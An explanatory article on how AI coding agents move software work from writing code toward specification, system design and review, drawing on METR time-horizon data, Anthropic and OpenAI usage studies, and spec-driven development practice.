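# How AI coding agents move software work from writing code to specification and system design

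## How software is made and what a coding agent does

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop with tools for reading files, editing code, and running commands and tests, so it can revise its work over many steps. Since 2025, agents have taken over much of the coding, and the people who direct them spend more of their time deciding what to build, designing the system and judging the result. Anthropic, the company behind the agent Claude Code, says its model wrote more than 80% of the code added to its own products in a recent month. *The massive change in how software is produced*, an explainer from Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute, cites that figure but warns that it comes from an interested party whose engineers work in an unusual way.

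### One feature, from request to upkeep

Take a small theatre that sells tickets on its own website. The manager wants a waiting list for sold-out shows.

The first job is to find out what the manager means. When somebody returns a ticket, does the next person in line get it automatically, or only an offer? How long does the offer last? What happens to a family of four when two seats come back? The written answers form a specification, which states what the software must do and within what limits, but doesn't include the code. A good specification includes acceptance criteria, which are checkable conditions that must hold before the work counts as done. One might be that if a customer does not accept an offered seat within two hours, the site offers it to the next person in line. Writing that sentence takes domain expertise, meaning knowledge of the problem the software is for (in this case,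 how theatregoers behave), but no programming.

The next step is system design, which means choosing a program's parts, their boundaries, the data they exchange and what each may depend on. The theatre's programmer must decide whether the waiting list belongs inside the ticketing part or in a separate one, and which part keeps the count of free seats. If both parts keep a count, the counts will eventually disagree, and the theatre could sell a seat that is already taken.

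No one writes code until this point. Code is instructions in a programming language that a computer can carry out, and all of a program's code together is its codebase. Along with the new code, the programmer writes tests, which are small programs that run the code and compare what happens with what should happen. One test might return a ticket, move a simulated clock forward two hours and confirm that the second customer has an offer. The test oracle is whatever decides whether the output is right, which here is the expected answer the programmer wrote into the test.

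The programmer submits the work as a pull request, a proposed change to the shared codebase. In code review, a colleague reads the proposal before accepting it and may notice a problem that no test covers, such as an offer email that shows every other customer's address. Release puts the accepted version on the computers that customers reach. Maintenance then continues for as long as the theatre uses the site, as the payment company changes its system, a privacy rule tightens, or the manager decides that members should go first. Real projects move back and forth between these stages, and maintenance often costs more than the first version. Gradient Institute compares writing code to drafting a paragraph, and building software to publishing and maintaining a public system that thousands of people depend on.

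### The agent's loop

The first AI coding tools helped programmers write short pieces of code. GitHub Copilot, launched in 2021, finished lines that a programmer had begun. Chat programs came next, and programmers copied code out of them by hand. In 2025 the main companies released agents. Anthropic released Claude Code in February. In May, OpenAI released Codex, and GitHub released a Copilot agent that accepts a whole task and returns a pull request.

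A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file. The harness is everything around the model that lets it work reliably (tools, documents, rules, tests, and feedback), and it opens files for the model. Suppose the theatre's programmer hands the waiting-list specification to an agent.

1. The harness sends the model the task, any standing instructions for the project and a description of the available tools.
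2. The model produces a proposed action in a fixed format, for instance a search of the codebase for whatever handles returned tickets.
3. The harness checks that its rules allow the action and runs it, preferably in a sandbox, a walled-off space where a mistake cannot touch real systems.
4. The harness adds the result to the text so far, whether matching lines of code or an error message, and sends the whole thing back to the model.
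5. The model proposes the next action, and the loop repeats until it hands in the task or reaches a limit on time or text.

In the theatre's case, the agent would spend most of the first rounds reading. In later rounds it would change files and run the tests. Suppose a test fails because two returns arrived at once and two customers were offered the same seat. The error message goes back to the model, which proposes a correction, and the harness runs the tests again. When they pass, the agent opens a pull request.

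The last step is the weak point, because something has to determine when the task is finished. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) counts the checks that define "done" as part of the harness, along with the sandbox, the tools and any memory kept between runs. If no test covers two simultaneous returns, the agent may well submit the version with the double booking.

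Long tasks also cause trouble because each round adds text, and the more text an agent has to process, the more likely it is to stray from its task. Osmani cites a rule of thumb from Dex Horthy, co-founder of HumanLayer, that an agent works well for three to ten steps and starts to lose track after twenty. That seems too pessimistic as a general limit, given the long tasks that agents now complete in tests, though those tests use tidier material than an old company codebase.

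A software factory runs many agents this way. They take work from a queue and turn specifications into working software, and people write or review little or none of the code.

### The time horizon

Older tests can barely measure how much a coding agent can do before it fails, because the best models now solve nearly all the problems in them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, the best models solved about a third in mid-2024 and roughly 95% two years later, according to Gradient Institute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced it and defined it as the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the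 task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages their successful times. Where it has no reliable human times it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in its usual form is

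p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the agent's chance of success, β the steepness of the decline, and h the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. The 80% horizon comes off the same curve and is always shorter; with β = 1 it would be a quarter of h.

METR's report of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has the latest figures. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. In January 2026, one of the measure's main developers still put the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months, or three- to fourfold growth a year (METR, 2026). Cotra (2026), a METR employee, gives an estimate for spring 2026 in *I underestimated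 AI capabilities (again)*. By March, Cotra's forecast for the whole year had begun to look too low.

| Model | METR published | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 4 hours 49 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Cotra |
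| Best public models | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | Kinniment and colleagues |

These rows rest on different versions of the task collection. The doubling time calculated from the first and last rows is nearly five months, probably because the newest tasks are harder. The individual values are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, and for Opus 4.6 from 5.3 to 66 hours. Press accounts of the November report differ as well. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, repeats a description of "about a work week" from the news site The Information, and adds that the human times in the new collection are mostly estimates.

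The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizon values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's earlier data, carried the uncertainty in human task times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician Fithian (2026), refitted results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much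 easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A 27-hour time horizon refers to work that would take a person 27 hours, though people often misread it as how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Tasks shorter than the horizon are not all safe to hand over. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR likens its two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer, and someone who already knew the project might finish it much sooner.

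METR's standard tasks omit parts of the theatre's software work, the largest being maintenance. The tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can grade them, so they resemble the work between a finished specification and passing tests. They don't involve finding out what the manager wants or coming back a year later to change the members' rule. METR also found that agents' results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of by an automatic check.

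The November report added some tasks that call for judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, and the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, newer models reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The research group Epoch AI got a similar result with work from its own office. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

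The investor Naam (2026) draws the harshest conclusion, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam calculates 80% horizons from data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal use. Faisal gives these as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, but they were made by converting scores on a different index into task lengths, not measured by METR, and the conversion adds its own error. Still, the gap between tidy tasks and office work is real, and METR acknowledges it in its own documents. The time horizon is good evidence that agents can now write large pieces of well-specified code, but poor evidence about whether the theatre will have a working waiting list next year.

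### Earlier ways of putting code out of sight

Programmers have moved away from writing the machine's own instructions before. In the early 1950s they wrote them almost directly, in machine code or in assembly language, which uses short abbreviations for the instructions. FORTRAN, which IBM released in 1957, let them write something close to algebra, and a program called a compiler translated it into machine instructions. *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that many programmers resisted because they were concerned about efficiency. They later accepted the change, and enthusiasts for coding agents now often compare agent-written code to compiled code, which they say nobody reads.

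The idea of a software factory is nearly as old. Osmani traces the term to a 1968 paper by the computer scientist Bob Bemer, "The economics of program production", and to the hope that companies could produce programs by a repeatable, measurable process, as a plant makes car parts. That hope mostly failed, and Osmani thinks this is partly because ideas are hard to mass-produce.

From VisiCalc in 1979 onward, spreadsheets let accountants and managers build working calculations out of formulas in cells, and few of them thought of it as programming. Low-code tools, so named in the 2010s, let office staff assemble forms, databases and approval steps on a screen with little typing. Both let people who were not programmers build software, but only what the grid or the supplied parts allowed. A coding agent works in ordinary programming languages, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of parts.

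### Vibe coding

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, named the new practice "vibe coding" in a post on X. He described it as a way of working in which you "forget that the code even exists". He told the AI what he wanted, often aloud, ran the result and pasted any error message back in without comment. If that failed, he worked around the fault or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew "beyond my usual comprehension", but he wrote that "it mostly works".

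The term soon came to be used more broadly than that description. Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a large computing society, used it for almost any programming by plain-language description, including professional work. Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, reviewed 266 academic and practitioner sources and needed two definitions to cover them. In the minimum definition, a developer states intent mainly in natural language, and a language model writes and revises the code under the developer's direction. The stricter one, which follows Karpathy, adds that the developer reads little or none of the code line by line and accepts or rejects it mainly by how it behaves. Sources between the two describe practices that extend to structured testing with human review.

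This makes many claims about vibe coding hard to compare. A success story may come from a team that reads every change, and a disaster from somebody who read nothing. Surveys are hard to interpret for the same reason. In a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, cited by Gradient Institute, nearly 77% of developers said vibe coding was not part of their professional work, but under the minimum definition many who use an agent at work would be doing it. That definition would even include spec-driven development, in which people write a detailed specification first and agents build from it.

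Karpathy's sense of vibe coding is more useful because it depends on one decision, whether a person reads the code. The theatre manager vibe codes the waiting list by describing it to an agent, joining it under two invented names to check that the offer arrives, and putting it live that afternoon without reading the code. A programmer who has an agent write the whole waiting list but then reviews the pull request line by line is not vibe coding.

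## Which decisions people keep and which agents take

Even when nobody reads the code, a person or an agent has to decide what the software should do, which approach to take, which files to change and when the work is finished. The largest count of who makes these decisions comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a session, a person types instructions, or prompts, and the agent works on each one in turn.

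### Planning and execution

Anthropic's researchers had a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the transcript of each session, list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to the person or to Claude. The model also sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, in which language, and which commands to run). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

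For the theatre's waiting list, setting the two-hour limit on offers would be planning, and choosing which file to put the timer in would be execution. System design decisions are harder to classify. For example, whether the waiting list keeps its own count of free seats is a question of approach, but an agent may well decide it while writing the code, without mentioning it. The percentages also weight all decisions equally, so one that leads to double-booked seats counts no more than the choice of a file name.

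A typical session has about four rounds. Claude takes around ten actions and produces about 2,400 words of output per prompt, though in about 2% of sessions it averages over 100 actions per prompt. It takes about eight actions per prompt in sessions where people make more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude makes more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The model also rated how expert each person seemed on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. The rating applies to the task, not the person's job. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. That accountant counts as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar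 language counts as a beginner.

In a typical novice session, the agent took about five actions and produced 600 words of output per prompt, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. Much of that gap seems to come from differences in the work. When Anthropic controlled for the kind and value of the task, the month, the person's occupation and the model family, each step up the expertise scale added 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, that compounds to roughly 40% more actions and 60% more output.

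Over the seven months, sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21%, and writing documents and analysing data grew from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average rose by 27%, though it calls these prices coarse. The fall in debugging could mean that agents make fewer mistakes, or that they fix more of them during other work. Each session gets a single label, so if an agent breaks something and fixes it while building a feature, the session counts as building.

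### Success by expertise and by occupation

Anthropic could not see what happened to the software after a session ended. It therefore used a model to rate, from the transcript, whether people had achieved their goals, and then to look for evidence. A "verified success" needs a favourable rating and at least one hard sign of success, which can be passing tests, a commit (a saved change in the project's history) or pull request that matches the work, or the person's explicit confirmation. If the theatre manager gets a working waiting list but leaves without confirming that it works, and there are no tests or commits, the session does not count as verified. This is why verified success rates are low even though people achieve at least part of their goal in most sessions.

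| Outcome | Rated novice | Rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate to expert) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate to expert) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate to expert) |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

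These rates compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupational group of the user. Most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, and further expertise adds little. At the theatre, a manager who knows the box office reasonably well would therefore get most of the benefit.

Occupation made less difference. The model inferred it in about 70% of sessions from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary, and was instructed not to treat coding itself as a sign of a coding job. People in software-related occupations reached verified success in 30% of their sessions, compared with 26% for everyone else. In sessions that produced code, the rates were 34% and 29% for verified success, and 89% and 88% for at least partial success. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group. Managers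 did slightly better than software engineers, which may be because they are good at delegating or just because they are more likely to tell Claude that it has done what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

This is weaker evidence for non-programmers than it appears, because success is measured against each person's own goal. A lawyer's script that flags missing clauses in contracts and an engineer's change to a payment system each count as one success. Someone who can't judge code may also be satisfied with software that has a serious fault.

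Some of the correlation between expertise and success may come from the way Anthropic measured it, since a model judged both from the same transcript. People who ask for tests are likely to get a higher expertise rating, and they are also more likely to end up with a passing test, which then verifies their success. When a session goes badly and Claude keeps correcting the person, the expertise rating probably falls.

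When Anthropic checked the model's labels, automatic usage records showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code. This supports the simple labels more than the judgments of expertise. For the classifications in general, Anthropic reports only that they match a stronger model's in a majority of sessions, and it says many sessions are too long and complex for human labels to serve as a definitive check. Anthropic also sells the product under study. The sample excludes use through other companies' code editors and automated pipelines, where people probably make the fewest decisions. The 70% figure therefore describes people who stay in conversation with the agent and may overstate how much planning people do across all use.

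### How many developers still review every change

The session study did not measure whether people read the code, but Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) examined this directly in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers work with agents for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years' professional experience.

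Nine of the 13 developers, all working in a field they knew, carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Three others had taken on unfamiliar tasks. They told the agent what they needed and did not necessarily read its code, but they watched its decisions closely and checked how the program behaved. The remaining developer did the coding and used the agent to explain how the existing system fitted together. Developers therefore reviewed everything when they knew the field well enough to find the mistakes, not simply because they were experienced.

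Control over design was more common. Eleven of the developers were creating new features, and all eleven controlled the plan. Eight wrote it themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one had the agent polish a human draft. Two of the eleven had plans of about 70 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six steps at a time.

The survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time. They disagreed about whether agents were suitable for high-level planning, with 23 responses against and 13 in favour. Twelve said agents could not replace human expertise or decisions, and nobody said they could. Huang and colleagues recruited these people through AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, which makes their caution more significant. But the group was small and was studied a year ago, and we can't tell from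 the observations what share of all developers reviewed everything even then.

Newer evidence on how often people review all the code is indirect. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that in the first half of 2026, more than 10% of users of OpenAI's Codex ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. The share of individual users who handed over at least one task that would take a person more than eight working hours grew nearly tenfold. At Anthropic, engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the news site The Decoder. Someone who spent an hour a day reading code would need a whole working day to read eight times as much at the same speed. Full review has probably become less common in such places, but these figures don't show by how much.

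### Tasks that OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI has measured how often agents complete a task without anyone stepping in, using data from its own research organisation, which includes people who build infrastructure as well as scientists. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures OpenAI published in November. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded unaided 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These rates are far lower than METR's time horizons would suggest, probably because real assignments are less tidy than test tasks.

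Success rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of assignments to watch training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those to write code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. Watching a run mostly means comparing measurements with expected values. Serving code has to be fast and correct across many machines at once, so there are more ways for a small error to make it useless.

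EconoTimes also reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents. If people learn which jobs agents do well and hand over more of those, the success rate rises even when the model stays the same. The higher rate would still reflect a real change in how people work, but it would be weaker evidence of what agents can do.

OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes what people still contributed. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, which OpenAI counted in tokens, or small pieces of text. That measure is bound to make planning look small, because a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while building it takes thousands of lines. OpenAI also states that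 people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### Shapiro's levels of delegation

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a scale for this kind of delegation, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. The table follows the programmer Simon Willison's summary in *The Five Levels*. Despite the title, the scale has six levels, numbered zero to five.

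| Level | Name | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spicy autocomplete | Writes the code, with suggestions or pasted snippets from a model |
| 1 | Coding intern | Hands over unimportant pieces and reviews them fully |
| 2 | Junior developer | Works in a pair with the model and reviews every line |
| 3 | Developer | Reviews code full time, most of it written by AI |
| 4 | Engineering team | Works on specifications and plans like a manager, while agents do the work |
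| 5 | Dark software factory | Supplies specifications to a process that turns them into software |

The "dark" in the last name refers to a factory staffed by robots, which don't need the lights on. Willison had spoken to one very small team that worked this way and never looked at the code. The people designed the system around the agents, and much of the agents' effort went into tests, demonstrations and simulations of other software. Some of the team had more than 20 years' experience with systems that had to be highly reliable. Willison found what they had built in a few months convincing, but could not share the details.

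The nine careful reviewers in the study by Huang and colleagues were at level 2 or 3. The level of Anthropic's average session is uncertain because the split between planning and execution resembles level 4, but the people involved may have read every line of code. OpenAI's researchers work at several levels at once. They can leave an agent to watch a training run, but they would be unwise to leave it alone with serving code, where agents fail three times out of four without help.

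For that reason, the levels describe pieces of work better than they describe people. Phoenix, in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, goes further, saying the level belongs to the repository (the stored codebase), not the developer or the model. On this view, a team can leave an agent alone for 12 hours only if the project's tests are good enough to catch what goes wrong in that time. That explains why a stronger model does not automatically let a team stop reviewing. The model still matters, because tests can reject bad serving code but can't make an agent produce good code, and OpenAI's success rates doubled in seven months.

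### Whether agents will take over planning next

Agents already do some of the planning. Claude made about 30% of the planning decisions in Anthropic's average session, and more than 80% in some sessions. Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment more directly by comparing its choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Much of a working day consists of such choices, so an agent that makes them well needs fewer instructions.

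Agents are also taking on whole tasks. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of the work from a broad prompt while a person supervises. OpenAI researchers said the ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

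There are good reasons to doubt that the rest of planning will follow as quickly. In the same interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop", meaning careless machine-made output. The next-step experiment dealt with choices within a project that a person had already picked, which is narrower than choosing the project. If models could supply the judgment that people bring, novices should do about as well as experts, but in the Anthropic study they did much worse. Anthropic proposes tracking that gap, since a narrower one would suggest that models had begun to supply this judgment.

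Some planning decisions also depend on what people want. Suppose the theatre must choose between offering returned tickets to members first and treating everybody alike. An agent can list the consequences, draft both rules and ask the manager the right question. But the answer depends on how the theatre wants to treat its customers. The codebase doesn't contain that information, so somebody would still have to choose even if the model were better.

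People also keep some decisions because they are responsible for the results. One developer surveyed by Huang and colleagues reviewed the agent's output independently because the developer, not the agent, was accountable for it. The Rundown AI describes a case at Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Claude did almost all the technical planning, but the engineer decided whether to approve the fix. An organisation could choose to let the agent approve fixes too, but the model's quality would be only one consideration in that choice.

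Agents will likely keep taking on more of the technical side of planning, such as finding an approach and breaking it into steps. There is much less evidence that they are taking over the choice of goals.

### Amodei's forecast

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that models would do most engineering work within 6 to 12 months, or between July 2026 and January 2027. As of early December 2026, most of that period has passed.

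The forecast has come true at Amodei's own company if engineering work means writing code, since The Decoder reports that Claude writes most of the code there. On the available figures, it has not come true for whole tasks. Claude led 26% of the work in August, well short of most of it, with tasks weighted by the time they would take a human. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, adds that AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the measured work, but none of it ran fully autonomously. At OpenAI, agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October.

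Both companies' figures describe AI research at firms that use agents unusually heavily, not engineering as a whole, and Anthropic's index relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Outside checks are limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on privileged access to the company, but it concerns the speed of research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

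As of the latest measurements, the forecast has therefore come true for code but not yet for engineering. It may soon come true for engineering too, since the share of work Claude led at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months.

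## Turning a goal into a specification

People still choose most of the goals, but an agent can work only from their words and what it finds in the codebase. Spec-driven development turns those words into a specification before the coding starts. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found specification files in more than 73,000 public projects on GitHub, almost all of them added in 2025 or later. Software engineers have recommended writing the specification first for about fifty years, but most projects skipped it because specifications took a lot of work to write and went out of date as the software changed. Writing one now takes much less work because agents can draft a specification in minutes and work from ordinary prose.

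### Five choices in one sentence

Suppose the theatre manager asks an agent to "refund customers who cancel within 14 days". Everyone at the theatre assumes the 14 days start at purchase, although the sentence doesn't mention it. Even then, at least five yes-or-no choices remain open:

- Does the customer have until midnight on the last day, even if that is more than 14 times 24 hours after the purchase?
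- Does the refund include the booking fee?
- Does the money go back to the customer's card, instead of becoming credit for another show?
- Can a customer who bought four tickets return only two?
- Can somebody cancel after the performance has taken place?

Each choice doubles the number of possible programs, so 2⁵ = 32 different programs fit the sentence. All of them would run without an error message, but the manager wants only one.

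If an agent guesses each choice correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, its chance of getting all five right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten open choices the chance is 35%, and with twenty it is 12%. Each answer from the manager removes one guess, so three answers would leave two of the five and raise the chance to 0.9², or 81%. Real guesses are not independent, so the chance of getting all five right without any answers could be anywhere from 50%, if the agent's mistakes never coincide, to 90%, if they always occur together.

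A colleague would probably ask about the booking fee. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents often make an assumption instead and return code that appears to answer the request. One developer interviewed for the paper complained that the agent is "making a decision even if I don't". Once the code exists, it is hard to tell whether an assumption came from the person or the agent. Small differences in wording matter too. Another developer's team writes "must" instead of "should", because an agent may treat "should" as optional.

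### From the goal to working code

GitHub's free toolkit Spec Kit takes an agent through the work in stages, each producing a text document that the next stage uses. The sequence below applies the steps in GitHub's *Adopting Spec Kit in an Existing Project* to the refunds.

1. **Goal.** The manager supplies the sentence, the reason for it (fewer calls to the box office) and anything that must stay the same, such as the rules for gift vouchers.
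2. **Requirements.** The agent drafts statements of what the site must do, preferably with one obligation in each.
3. **Questions.** The agent looks for gaps and asks about them. As Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* describes this step, the person answers each question and the agent updates the specification.
4. **Acceptance criteria.** The agent adds a criterion for each answer.
5. **Plan.** The agent proposes a technical approach, for instance sending refunds through the payment company's existing service.
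6. **Tasks.** The agent breaks the plan into small jobs, then checks that the specification, plan and tasks agree.
7. **Code.** The agent carries out the tasks, and the team reviews the code and documents together.
8. **Revision.** The agent looks for remaining gaps between the documents and the code. If it finds any, it adds tasks and repeats the work.

The agent does most of the writing at every stage. In GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, the person criticises each document before the agent moves on. The manager's answers might lead to the refund criteria below. In every row, the customer buys tickets at 10:00 on 1 March and pays £40 for each ticket, plus a £3 booking fee for the order.

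| Question | Answer | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Until midnight on the last day? | Yes | The site accepts a cancellation at 23:00 on 15 March |
| Include the booking fee? | No | A customer who returns a single ticket gets £40, not £43 |
| Back to the card? | Yes | The money goes to the card that paid for the order |
| Part of an order? | Yes | A customer who returns two of four tickets gets £80, and the other two stay valid |
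| After the performance? | No | For a show on 5 March, the site refuses a cancellation on 6 March |

Each answer halves the number of programs that fit, from 32 down to one. The examples must be chosen carefully, because many would not rule out any programs. A cancellation at noon on 3 March gets a refund under either reading of the deadline. One at 23:00 on 15 March gets a refund only if the customer has until midnight, because exactly 14 days would have ended at 10:00 that morning.

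Working through examples also turns up questions that nobody thought to ask. If the four tickets came with a family discount, do the two that remain still qualify for it? People can easily miss that question when they read the rule "customers may return part of an order", but they run into it when they work through an example with real prices. If the manager needs time to decide, the specification should mark the point as unresolved so that the agent doesn't guess.

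Using such marks is one of 40 practices that Claudino and colleagues recommend, based on the best specifications among 114 open-source projects. They also recommend stating exclusions, unusual cases and measurable limits. For example, one project required search results within five seconds for networks of up to 500 devices.

When the result is wrong, the team has to decide whether to fix the code or revise the specification, as Piskala (2026) explains in *Spec-Driven Development*. If the site pays back £43 for a single ticket, the specification is right and the agent should correct the code. But if the theatre cancels a show three weeks after a customer bought a ticket, and the site refuses the refund because 14 days have passed, the code follows the specification and the specification is wrong. The team should then add a rule and a criterion for shows that the theatre cancels, and have the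 agent change the code to match. A test that only compares the code with the specification would miss this mistake. This is one reason some teams also write scenarios, which describe a customer's whole path through the site, and keep them apart from the code.

### The objections of Dijkstra and Brooks

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra rejected programming in ordinary language in a note from the late 1970s, "On the foolishness of 'natural language programming'". Dijkstra argued that a formal notation is useful because it is narrow, with a few simple rules that exclude many kinds of nonsense people can hardly avoid in everyday speech. Mathematics had made its great advances after symbols replaced prose, so Dijkstra thought returning to prose would be a step backwards. Dijkstra also argued that people using a machine that accepted plain language would still have to be precise. The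 refund sentence supports this argument, because it sounds clear but has 32 meanings.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, raised a different problem in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". He separated the accidental difficulties of software, which come from getting ideas into a form that a machine can run, from the essential ones, which come from the ideas themselves. He argued that the hardest part of building software is deciding precisely what to build. Faster ways of writing code reduce only the accidental difficulties. Cao (2026), in *Agentic Software*, predicts that people working with agents will need to specify only what result they want, not how to produce it. By Brooks's argument, specifying that result would still be the hardest part.

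Both arguments predate tools that could help clarify a goal. A compiler either translates a program or rejects it, but an agent can ask whether the refund includes the fee. It can infer from the theatre's existing terms of sale that refunds go back to the card. It can also show the manager a draft, which helps with Brooks's problem because people often find out what they want by seeing something they don't want. Among the 21 practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed, one read the agent's drafts while asking "is that what I want?", and others built a rough version first when they had only a vague idea.

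This reply answers Dijkstra less well, because it depends on the agent noticing that something is missing. Claudino and colleagues cite research in which agents struggled to recognise missing information, even when asking for it would have improved their solutions. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025), a software developer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes meeting Dijkstra's problem in practice. Böckeler generated code several times from the same specification and got different results. Making the code more repeatable meant making the specification more and more specific.

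If that process went on until only one program fitted, the specification would be about as long and exact as code. It rarely needs to go that far. The manager cares about the booking fee but not about file names, so the agent can choose those. Dijkstra was right that somebody has to supply the precision, but people need to supply it only where the differences between possible programs matter to them. However, they may not know in advance which differences will matter.

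### How long the specification lasts

Böckeler distinguishes three forms of spec-driven development by what happens to the specification after the first version of the software is built. Suppose the theatre later extends the refund period from 14 days to 30.

| Form | What the team does about the change | Tool that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Spec-first | Writes a new specification for this change and leaves the old one as a record, or deletes it | Spec Kit, if the team keeps its old specifications as records |
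| Spec-anchored | Changes 14 to 30 in the existing specification, and the agent brings the code into line | Kiro; OpenSpec |
| Spec-as-source | Changes 14 to 30 in the specification, and the agent generates code that no person edits | Tessl's framework, experimental in 2025 |

The tools do not fit these forms exactly. Amazon's Kiro keeps one specification for each feature. OpenSpec, from Fission AI, keeps a lasting specification for each part of the system and a separate record of every change. Spec Kit lets the team choose.

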